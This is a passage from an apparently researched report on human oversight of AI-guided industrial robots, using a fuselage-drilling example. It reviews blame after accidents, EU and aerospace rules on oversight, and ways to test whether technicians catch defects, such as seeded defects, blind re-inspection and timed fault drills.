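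*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. But a clogged filter that helped start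 the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that the blame stopped with them. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents outside factories and their press coverage, so it shows that this pattern of blame occurs but not how often. The door plug investigation shows that the pattern is avoidable, since the NTSB's probable cause concerned the company's training, guidance and oversight.

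The technician who signed for hole 214 based only on a green light would fit Elish's description well. The sheet shows who signed for the hole, but probably not who approved the thrust limit, the training data that included too few worn bits, or the decision to have one person watch six robots.

One objection is that someone must remain answerable. If every error is the system's fault, a technician who signs off without doing the gauge check has an easy excuse, and so does everyone above them. Customers and regulators also need a person they can question. This is a good objection to a policy of never blaming anyone. It has less force against Elish, who wants attention to reach other people with equal or greater control, which would make more people answerable for an accident.

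The NTSB takes a similar position in recommending a just culture, in which an organisation learns from honest mistakes but does not tolerate unacceptable behaviour. The two are easier to tell apart if each person signs for what they control. The technician is responsible for taking the gauge reading and recording it truthfully, an engineer for the alarm limit and the model's approval, and a manager for the number of robots per technician. If a supervisor releases a panel that the technician has flagged, the supervisor signs for the release. This won't settle every case, because a technician with too many robots may skip a check that was technically possible, but the file would show the manager's decision as well as the technician's.

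### Oversight as a job

Incentives and blame influence what technicians do about a fault. Whether they keep looking for faults also depends on what the job is like. Two studies led by Cedric Faas at Saarland University in Germany examined this, but both took place at universities, so they are only indirect evidence about factories.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops of three people each for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. All 12 participants had graded student work in computer science or psychology. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. In a second session, they designed paper mock-ups of a better interface.

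Most participants first regraded every answer themselves. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and later preferred to focus on cases where the AI seemed likely to be wrong or a student might fail unfairly. They wanted to understand their role and the AI's weaknesses, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues. The study drew on these wishes and a psychological model of good work to produce 12 design considerations. One was to provide a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, so that people would not feel obliged to judge every answer.

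That suggestion could be bad advice for a quality checkpoint, where the plant needs to know that someone has checked the part. Redoing the work can also be useful, because an independent gauge reading can catch a silent error. The study didn't measure how many grading errors people caught, so it can't show which approach worked best.

One participant felt bad about lowering a grade that the AI had set too high, because the student would otherwise have had more points, and "I screwed them up". Accepting the AI's grade involved no such feeling. A technician deciding whether to stop may likewise feel worse about rejecting a panel than about letting it through, even with no bonus at stake. Another participant felt safer sharing responsibility with the AI, but this leaves it unclear who answers for the result. Someone in a different group objected that "somebody should be responsible for the grade",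 and that it couldn't be the AI.

The second study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed the real work of eight tutors on a statistics course for three months, longer than the first study. Besides teaching, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students who used it, and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and collected four rounds of questionnaires. They used action research, in which researchers study a problem, change something and observe the effect.

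The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. They complained about repetition and about not knowing whether their feedback had any effect. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and gave it contradictory feedback.

In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions using the tutors' feedback, but only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. The study included only eight people and about three weeks of using the new interface, so it can identify problems to look for but can't measure how much each change helped. It also didn't test whether happier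 tutors found more errors.

Factory technicians are probably also unsure whether their reports make a difference. A technician who flags a burr and never hears what happened to the panel has little reason to flag the next one, like the Boeing staff who doubted that a report would change anything. An engineer could send the technician the gauge result and the final decision within a day or two, which would take a few minutes per case. This feedback would also show technicians which of their stops had been unnecessary, so a supervisor would have to make clear that its purpose was to help them judge the next hole.

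The tutors' disagreements matter more for scratches, sealant and other features that technicians judge by eye than for drilled holes, where a drawing sets the permitted diameter and burr height. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply a missing standard, and that someone has to set it and take responsibility for it. If a plant leaves the permitted depth of a scratch vague, each technician has to choose a limit and may later be blamed for choosing the wrong one.

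## What laws and standards require of human oversight in factories

Three sets of rules apply to a factory robot. Worker safety rules require employers to protect and train their staff. Product safety rules cover the robot itself and bind the companies that make or import it. Product quality rules bind the manufacturer of the finished goods, usually through a customer's contract or an industry regulator such as an aviation authority.

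AI safety law may not cover a badly drilled hole in a fuselage panel, because the hole is mainly a quality problem. Suppose the drilling robot runs two learned models, one that finds hole positions in camera images and one that detects people and slows the arm when someone comes near. If the model that detects people fails, the arm could hit a technician, which is the kind of risk that AI rules for machinery address. An error in the positioning model that puts a hole two millimetres off endangers nobody on the floor. The hole could still endanger passengers years later, but aviation law deals with that risk by regulating how manufacturers design, build and inspect aircraft.

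### Article 14 of the EU AI Act, duty by duty

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed legal account of human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The article covers only high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if the product is of a type that an outside body must assess and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet, and after a 2026 amendment it will not apply directly to factory machinery. It still matters because the Commission must write matching requirements for machinery.

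The first paragraph requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The second defines the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which does not include product losses such as scrapped panels. The third requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A developer can build a measure into the system, such as a button that stops the drill after the current hole, or specify one for the plant to carry out, such as gauging every tenth hole.

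The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". These include understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. At the drill, the developer would have to tell technicians that the bit rating is estimated from thrust and that the training data included few worn bits, because a green light alone would probably not be enough.

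They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is the weakest of the five duties, because a technician can know about the bias and still search a panel less carefully. Article 14 also does not mention the opposite error, overruling the AI when it is right, which accounted for most of the errors Siemens workers made when they saw only the AI's score.

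Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available. A heatmap is one such tool, but the article does not expressly require anyone to test whether the heatmap marks the right places.

Under the last two duties, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A technician who has both powers could still lose a bonus for using them. An emergency stop that is safe for people can also ruin the part, for example by leaving the bit halfway through a panel.

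Article 14 requires two people to separately verify a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

These duties fall on the developer. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it at their workplace. The article does not define "support", but a technician overseeing six robots with no time to gauge a hole could reasonably argue that the plant hasn't provided it.

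### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

For factories, the larger change was to move machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and review of the law. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, through delegated acts. The Commission writes these rules under powers granted by a law, and they take effect unless the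 European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI requirements for machinery are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the AI Act provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. They include Article 14, on human oversight, and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Under Article 14, the robot's maker will have to make oversight possible. But the list omits Article 26, so nothing on it requires the plant to assign oversight to a competent person with authority and support.

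EU workplace directives partly fill this gap by requiring employers to train people who use work equipment. The Commission could also require manufacturers to describe the overseer's training in their instructions. But the Machinery Regulation is poorly suited to imposing duties on plants, because its requirements are aimed at manufacturers and others who put machines on the market, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so an aircraft maker that designs its own drilling robot would take on a manufacturer's duties.

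### When factory AI counts as a safety component

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that a plant uses only for "non-safety related aspects" of automation, quality control and similar functions does not qualify. Under a further paragraph, such AI does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2028 as the date these new paragraphs start to apply.

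The European Union explains in the law's recitals, which set out the reasons for it, that the old definition could classify systems as high-risk without good reason. An AI system that sorts scratched cooker hoods from clean ones should clearly be excluded from the high-risk category.

The fuselage panel is harder to classify. An AI system that inspects fastener holes does quality control, but if it passes a cracked hole, the aircraft could eventually fail. It is unclear from the text whether the danger has to arise in the factory, so a lawyer could argue that hole inspection is safety-related. This probably wouldn't make the system high-risk, because it would also have to belong to a product that requires outside assessment, and the Machinery Regulation requires this for machine learning only where it ensures a safety function. The model that detects people would meet that test, but the models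 that find holes and rate bits almost certainly would not.

### The arguments for and against the change

Supporters of the change want to avoid applying two overlapping laws to the same machine. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both require risk assessment, documentation and proof of conformity, and a small robot maker would have had to work out how they fit together. Technical standards were also late, so companies faced deadlines without agreed ways to comply. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a text that removes the overlap "while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety".

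*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, says the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from Eurogip, a French body concerned with occupational risks, accepts that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than eliminate them, but says the result depends on the delegated acts.

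Eurogip's point is the more serious concern for technicians. Until the Commission adopts those acts, neither supporters nor critics can show whether the protection has been preserved or reduced. The omission of Article 26 is easier to judge because it is already in the text. The case for a single machinery law is reasonable, but removing the overlap didn't require dropping the employer's duty to appoint a competent overseer, a duty the robot's maker can't perform.

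### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and includes some requirements for learned behaviour. They cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves as intended.

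The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning from technicians' corrections seems to fit the term. But if engineers retrain the model separately and install the new version every quarter, the model doesn't change while the robot works, and the maker could argue that these requirements don't apply. Most of the risks in this kind of model come from images unlike its training data, and they exist whether or not the model keeps learning.

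Where the requirements apply, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety. The regulation doesn't specify who must be able to do this, so a plant might comply by relying on the supplier's engineers. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including changes during learning, that could create a hazard. A technician's mistaken correction therefore must not teach the robot to swing its arm into a walkway, but this rule doesn't stop it from teaching the robot to put holes in the wrong place.

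Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it available for one year. Under this requirement, the data may be used only to show an authority that the machine complies. The record would cover the model that slows the arm near people, but not the one that rated the worn bit as good. Even if it did, the one-year period would end long before a crack that appears eight years later. The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to it. Technicians could use similar evidence to learn about model updates, but the regulation doesn't require it for software that affects only the quality of the work.

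The design rules on ergonomics are closer to technicians' daily work. Makers must reduce fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible, and avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The rule on monitoring is sensible given how quickly attention declined in Mackworth's clock experiments, and it counts against any safety case that depends on someone watching a screen for eight hours. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand.

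The most specific rules on supervision concern autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can ensure their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. A wheeled humanoid robot could fall into this group, while a drilling arm bolted to the floor would not. Where a supervisory function is relevant:

- the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention;
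- the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see its working area directly or through a device such as a camera;
- the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

These are strong requirements for preventing collisions, but they don't limit how many machines one person may supervise, and they give the supervisor no remote way to correct a badly placed part. The definition also describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor may be away from the screen when an alert arrives. The machine's own control system must therefore perform the safety functions.

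### What applies before August 2028

Until 20 January 2027, manufacturers follow the Machinery Directive of 2006, which predates today's machine-learning robots and has no rules specific to them. The Machinery Regulation then replaces it and brings in the requirements on self-evolving behaviour. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before the changeover.

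Until equivalent standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers of high-risk AI for machinery can show compliance by following the technical standards written for the AI Act, once those are available.

Article 4 of the AI Act probably does apply to the drilling model today. It requires companies that supply or use AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the staff's training and the setting. Since the Omnibus, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy or guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A short course on how the drilling model fails might satisfy the duty, even if nobody checked what the technicians remembered. On a literal reading, the duty doesn't apply to high-risk AI in machinery, because Article 4 is not among the provisions that still apply to Section B products. That result seems hard to justify, since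 the duty would cover the model that finds holes but not the one that protects people.

### ISO 10218 and robot safety

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition, from 2025, replaced the 2011 edition. Its first part is for companies that make robots, and its second is for those that build robots into working cells. The new edition makes the requirements for safety-related control functions more explicit, adds cybersecurity where it affects safety, and incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace.

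The standard covers much of what a technician needs to intervene safely, including emergency stops, protective stops, speed limits in manual mode and the three-position switch on the teach pendant. It is meant to prevent injuries, so a cell could comply fully even if its robot drilled holes in the wrong places.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, a machine that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. A plant that buys a robot "certified to ISO 10218" therefore has to check whether the certificate covers its own cell, with its tool, fence and neighbouring robots.

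### Aerospace rules on inspection and process approval

Aviation regulators approve manufacturers as well as aircraft designs. To hold a production approval in the United States or the EU, a company must have a quality system for controlling its processes, inspecting its products and keeping nonconforming parts off aircraft. Most large manufacturers also require suppliers to follow AS9100 (EN 9100 in Europe), which adds aerospace requirements to the general quality standard ISO 9001. The edition in general use dates from 2016, and the industry group responsible for it planned to publish a successor, IA9100, around the end of 2026.

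AS9100, the aerospace quality management standard, requires a plant to validate software that controls production before using it, to keep evidence that parts meet their acceptance criteria, and to record who authorised their release. If a part is out of tolerance, the plant must identify and control it until an authorised person decides what to do with it. These requirements apply whether or not the robot uses AI.

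However, the rules generally require a check without requiring a person to make it. A validated probe can measure the hole, and a plant can check only a sample of holes if the sampling has a sound statistical basis. A manufacturer could therefore comply without any technician gauging holes. That may be acceptable for a diameter, which a probe measures well, but it is riskier for a burr or a rough wall that the probe wasn't designed to detect.

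AS9100 also requires a plant to verify a new production process on a representative part from the first run, a check called first article inspection. The plant must repeat the inspection after any change that invalidates the original result. The companion standard AS9102 lists changes that require a new inspection, including a change to a numerical control program that could affect the part's fit, form or function. Retraining a drilling model should likewise trigger a new inspection, but a plant that treats the update as routine maintenance could easily miss this. Since one good part is weak evidence that a learned model works reliably, a plant should probably inspect several panels that cover the variation the model is likely to encounter.

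Special processes, such as bonding, are those whose results nobody can fully verify afterwards. They need approved equipment, qualified people and defined conditions for keeping the approval. A plant has good reason to apply similar controls when a robot drills and fastens in one cycle.

### The EU's draft rules on AI in medicine manufacturing

The draft Annex 22 would be the first part of the EU's good manufacturing practice rules, which govern how manufacturers produce and check medicines consistently, to be devoted to AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that the public consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected the final text by the end of the year. Until then, manufacturers rely on Annex 11, a general text on computerised systems last substantively updated in 2011 (European Pharmaceutical Review).

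For critical uses, such as deciding whether a vial is contaminated, the consultation draft would allow only fixed models that always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude generative AI, such as large language models, and models that keep learning. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, many respondents wanted the limits to depend on risk and intended use instead of the type of technology. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA was reassessing the exclusion and had scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

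A fixed model is easier to test, and a manufacturer can reproduce its decision when investigating a bad batch. But it can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar vial, and a generative model that only drafts a report for a person to check may pose little risk.

The draft's guidance on human reviewers is more useful for other industries. It says that a manufacturer that relies on a person to review a model's output, and has therefore tested the model less thoroughly, should define that person's responsibilities and monitor their training and performance, as it would for any manual process. The draft also says that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a company would need to know how accurate its human inspectors were before it installed the AI, and plants often don't know this.

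### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires human oversight of AI in factories. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules for machine guarding and lockout, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of the robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopted the new ISO text in 2025. The standard is voluntary, but an employer that ignores it may find it harder to argue that a hazard was unknown.

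The Federal Aviation Administration's production rules for aircraft apply whether a person or a robot drills the holes. Federal law also protects employees of aircraft manufacturers from retaliation for reporting suspected violations of air-safety rules. This protection could help a technician who reports that a supervisor released a flagged panel. It does little for a technician who stops production unnecessarily and, for example, loses a bonus.

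Under the Food and Drug Administration's medicine manufacturing rules, certain steps, such as weighing ingredients, normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. Suitable automated equipment can replace one of them if a person checks that the equipment performed the operation properly. This gives the remaining person a clear task, but it doesn't establish how often that person would notice a fault.

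### The drilling robot under these rules

The table compares the rules with the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose. "Secures" means a rule contains a firm requirement that would largely meet the condition, within the rule's scope. "Mentions" means it addresses the condition only partly or in general terms. The ratings are judgements, and a lawyer might dispute some of them.

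| Rule | Covers a bad hole? | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not | Secures | Secures | Mentions | Omits |
| Machinery Regulation | No, unless it endangers someone | Secures | Mentions | Mentions | Omits |
| ISO 10218 | No | Secures | Mentions | Mentions | Omits |
| Aerospace quality rules | Yes | Secures | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions |
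| Draft Annex 22 | No, medicines only | Mentions | Secures | Mentions | Omits |
| US workplace safety rules | No | Secures | Mentions | Omits | Mentions |

The rules are strongest on causal power, the ability to intervene, but most of them require it to prevent injuries. Machinery law gives the technician at the drill an emergency stop, and the aerospace rules give them a way to hold back the panel. No rule requires a button that stops the robot with its bit clear of the metal, though this would be the most useful control when the technician suspects a bad hole.

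The rules do less to ensure that technicians have the information they need where it matters most for quality. The aerospace rules require evidence about the hole, but they don't require the plant to tell the technician how the bit rating works or when an update has changed the model's errors. Article 14 would require much of this if the bit-rating model were a high-risk system, but it almost certainly isn't.

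The Machinery Regulation is the most specific on self-control, requiring machines to be designed to avoid lengthy monitoring. The employer still decides the length of the shift and how many robots the technician watches. EU working-time law limits hours and requires rest, but even a rested person can lose concentration after watching a robot drill two thousand holes without a fault.

Laws and standards give the least attention to fitting intentions. AS9100 requires people to know how they contribute to product safety and why ethical behaviour matters. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't stop a plant from paying a bonus per panel. EU workplace law protects workers who leave their station because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. A burr on a drilled hole doesn't meet that standard, so a technician who stops the line because of one depends on the plant's own policy for protection.

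A plant could comply with every rule that applies to this robot without knowing how many worn bits its technicians catch. The draft medicine rules come closest to requiring that figure, because monitoring a reviewer's performance involves checking some of their decisions against the correct answers. An aircraft manufacturer could make the same checks voluntarily.

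## How to test whether oversight works

A plant's existing paperwork can't show how many bad holes its technicians catch. Training records prove only that a technician attended a course, and signatures only that somebody signed, as the final approval beside the 737-9 door plug showed.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test measures how often people notice errors and correct them properly while overseeing the system for a set time. Such tests require expertise to run, and the results may not carry over to another setting. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest adding a test where a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems too lenient for a fuselage panel,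 because a plant can clearly meet every item on a checklist without knowing how often its technicians catch errors.

Override counts have the same weakness, although they look more informative. Suppose that at each of three plants, a technician checks 10,000 holes that the robot has accepted and overrules the robot 20 times.

| Bad holes the robot accepted | Bad holes the technician stopped | Good holes the technician stopped | Escapes |
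|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The override rate is 0.2% in all three cases. A rate of zero could mean that the robot is excellent or that the technician has stopped looking. A high rate is no more reliable as a sign of good oversight, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns. Even so, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If technicians at the drill had to meet a quota of overrides, they would mostly learn to reject good holes.

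### Seeded defects: the airport model

The best-studied example of seeding comes from airport security. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the security officer, known as a screener, suspects a prohibited item, they press a button and the screen immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the projection. Airports typically project items into the images of 1–4% of bags.

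Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so the scores reflect real ability.

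Projected items also make screeners look better than they are, since screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of real ones. Some projected items are probably too easy to spot. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of an airport's images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. Average scores also rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether screeners improved or came to recognise the pictures.

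Where technicians work from camera images, a factory can copy the method directly by inserting a stored image of a burr into the picture of a good hole. This tests only what technicians see. Airports have the same limitation, and still need covert tests partly because a projected image of a gun can't test a manual bag search. To test how technicians check holes by gauge or touch, a plant needs a real bad hole. Rather than drill one in a good fuselage, an engineer can return a scrapped panel to the inspection queue under a new serial number, or mix rejected parts with good ones if the parts are small. The production system must block those serial numbers from leaving the plant, and someone must count the planted parts back in, so that a defective part isn't shipped if technicians miss it.

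The basic measure is the share of seeds caught, reported separately for each type of defect. If 3% of the parts are seeds, inspection takes about 3% longer, and preparing the seeds probably costs more than the extra inspection time. Technicians can game the test by learning to recognise reused panels or by warning each other, and managers can game it by choosing easy defects. Someone outside production should therefore choose the seeds, confirm each defect by measurement and retire it after a few uses. The draft Annex 22 on medicine manufacturing has similar rules for AI models, under which staff who have had access to the test data should not train the model and the manufacturer should record how many times it has used the data.

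Seeding also changes the catch rate it measures. In the earlier example, technicians who reviewed the parts an AI had accepted would find five defective ones among 9,707. Seeding at the airport's rate of 2.9% would add about 280 more. The extra defects should help technicians stay alert, but the measured catch rate then holds only while the seeding continues. Because nearly every defect would be a seed, a technician might also start to assume that a real burr is one. A plant can guard against this by quarantining every rejected part until someone outside the shift confirms that it was a seed.

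### How many seeds are enough

Suppose technicians catch all 60 seeded defects. If their true miss rate were 5%, they would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching them all. The plant can therefore be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 5% of defects like these. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% takes about 300 seeded defects with no misses. If they miss three of the 60, their true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

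These limits apply to all defect types combined. If the 60 seeds include ten of each of six types, a technician who catches all ten seeded oval holes could still be missing up to 26% of oval holes in general. It makes sense to use most of the seeds for defects that would be dangerous in service and that the AI tends to miss.

Detecting a decline in the catch rate takes even more seeds. A plant needs about 200 before the change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80%. Langer and colleagues don't specify how often to retest, but mention software updates and staff changes as possible triggers. Few aircraft plants could collect 200 seeds between monthly updates.

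Comparing individual technicians is harder still. Psychologists measure the reliability of a test as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average score stayed below 90%. Over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and 0.9 took 481. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. A factory will usually do better to pool its technicians' results and judge the checkpoint as a whole.

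### Separating ability from strictness

The plant also has to count false rejects, for instance by gauging each rejected part again, because a technician who rejected every part would catch every seeded defect. The airport data had no usable count of false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as oversized liquids.

With both rates, signal detection theory gives a technician's sensitivity (ability) and criterion (strictness). In the simplest version,

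sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-reject rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-reject rate)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Take an inspector whose results change between January and June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-reject rate | 5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.5 | 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.3 |
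| Criterion | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The inspector now misses twice as many defects, mainly because of a greater reluctance to reject parts rather than a loss of skill. Sensitivity has hardly fallen, while the criterion has more than doubled. If sensitivity had stayed at January's level and the false reject rate had still dropped to June's 2%, the catch rate would be 67%, so about two-thirds of the drop comes from the greater reluctance to reject. A refresher course on burrs would probably not help this inspector much. The plant should find out what happens to people who reject parts, and whether that changed in the spring.

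If these figures came from 60 seeds and 1,000 good holes in each month, chance could easily explain the small fall in sensitivity but not the change in criterion.

### Blind re-inspection

Blind re-inspection tests oversight on real defects, so it doesn't depend on the plant's guess about what they look like, as seeding does. A second inspector, preferably with a better instrument, checks a random batch that a technician has already judged, without seeing the technician's verdicts. For drilled holes, this has to happen before the fasteners go in.

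The overlap between the two sets of verdicts can be used to estimate how many defects both people missed. Suppose the technician finds 40 bad holes and the second inspector finds 30, all confirmed by a gauge, and 24 holes are on both lists. The technician caught 24 of the second inspector's 30, or 80%. The technician's 40 are therefore probably about 80% of all the bad holes, which would make the total about 50. Together they found 46, so about four were missed by both. The estimate will be too low if they overlook the same kinds of defect, as people who trained together may well do.

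Having a second inspector recheck accepted holes takes a lot of time when defects are rare. If one accepted hole in 1,000 is bad, the inspector has to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. The results are also easy to skew, because a supervisor can pick tidy panels and an inspector who knows whose work it is may be lenient with a colleague. Drawing the batch at random and hiding a few known bad holes in it would expose both problems.

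### Timed fault drills

Seeded defects and re-inspection test whether people find bad parts, but not whether they can stop a robot in time. To test that, an engineer introduces a fault while the robot is working on a scrap panel, for example by gradually shifting the hole positions to imitate oil on the camera lens. Nobody should be inside the cell during the test. Response time is measured from the first sign the technician could have noticed until the robot stops. An observer also records whether the technician found the cause and quarantined the right parts.

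The measure should be the share of drills in which the robot stopped before it would have done damage. An average response time can hide failures. Eight responses of 20 seconds and two of 90 average 34 seconds, which is within a 48-second limit, but the robot would have damaged the panel twice. A small number of drills also proves little. Even if 20 out of 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

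A 20-minute oversight drill takes up the engineer's time and reduces output by about 40 holes at the robot's usual pace. Managers can make the results look good by running drills on quiet mornings, when the technician is standing at the controls and half expects one. Random timing would prevent this, provided it includes night shifts and moments when another robot needs attention.

### Robot alone, technician alone, and both

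To find out whether the human check adds anything, the plant needs parts whose true condition it knows. The AI judges all of them. Half the technicians judge the first half of the parts with the AI's advice and the second half without it, and the other technicians do the reverse. This way, no technician sees a part twice, and the comparison isn't biased if one half is harder to judge. The plant then compares escapes and false rejects for the AI alone, the technicians alone and the two together.

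In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, mostly outside factories, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Manufacturers therefore shouldn't assume that a technician overseeing an AI-guided robot will do better than either would alone.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software agents in offices and hospitals, proposes a way to make tests of oversight harder to game. The evaluator sets a reliability target, uses one set of cases to find the cheapest rule for human review that meets it, then freezes the rule and tests it on new cases. Without this last step, a plant could adjust its thresholds until its own test parts gave a good result.

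The method has been tried on AI systems that audit patient records. Working alone, two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and only 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. A plant that chose between two inspection systems by accuracy alone could therefore end up doing about a third more review than it needed. The method also requires figures for how well reviewers perform, which a plant should take from its seeded defects.

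The comparison is the most expensive of these tests because it takes up several technicians' time and needs hundreds of parts with verified labels. It is probably worth doing before a plant adopts an AI system and after major changes, with seeding tests in between.

### Finding out why a test failed

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps to organise these tests. It judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails. Fault drills can test this. The second is error detection, where the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Seeded errors and re-inspection can measure this. The third is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough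 that the two together outperform either alone. Testing for synergy requires comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

They also list five preconditions for monitoring and intervening, which help diagnose a failure. The last column gives a simple check for each.

| Precondition | What may be wrong at the drill | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The burr is on the far side of the panel | Ask an engineer to find it with the technician's tools |
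| The technician detects it | The burr is visible, but the technician didn't look there | Point to the spot and ask again |
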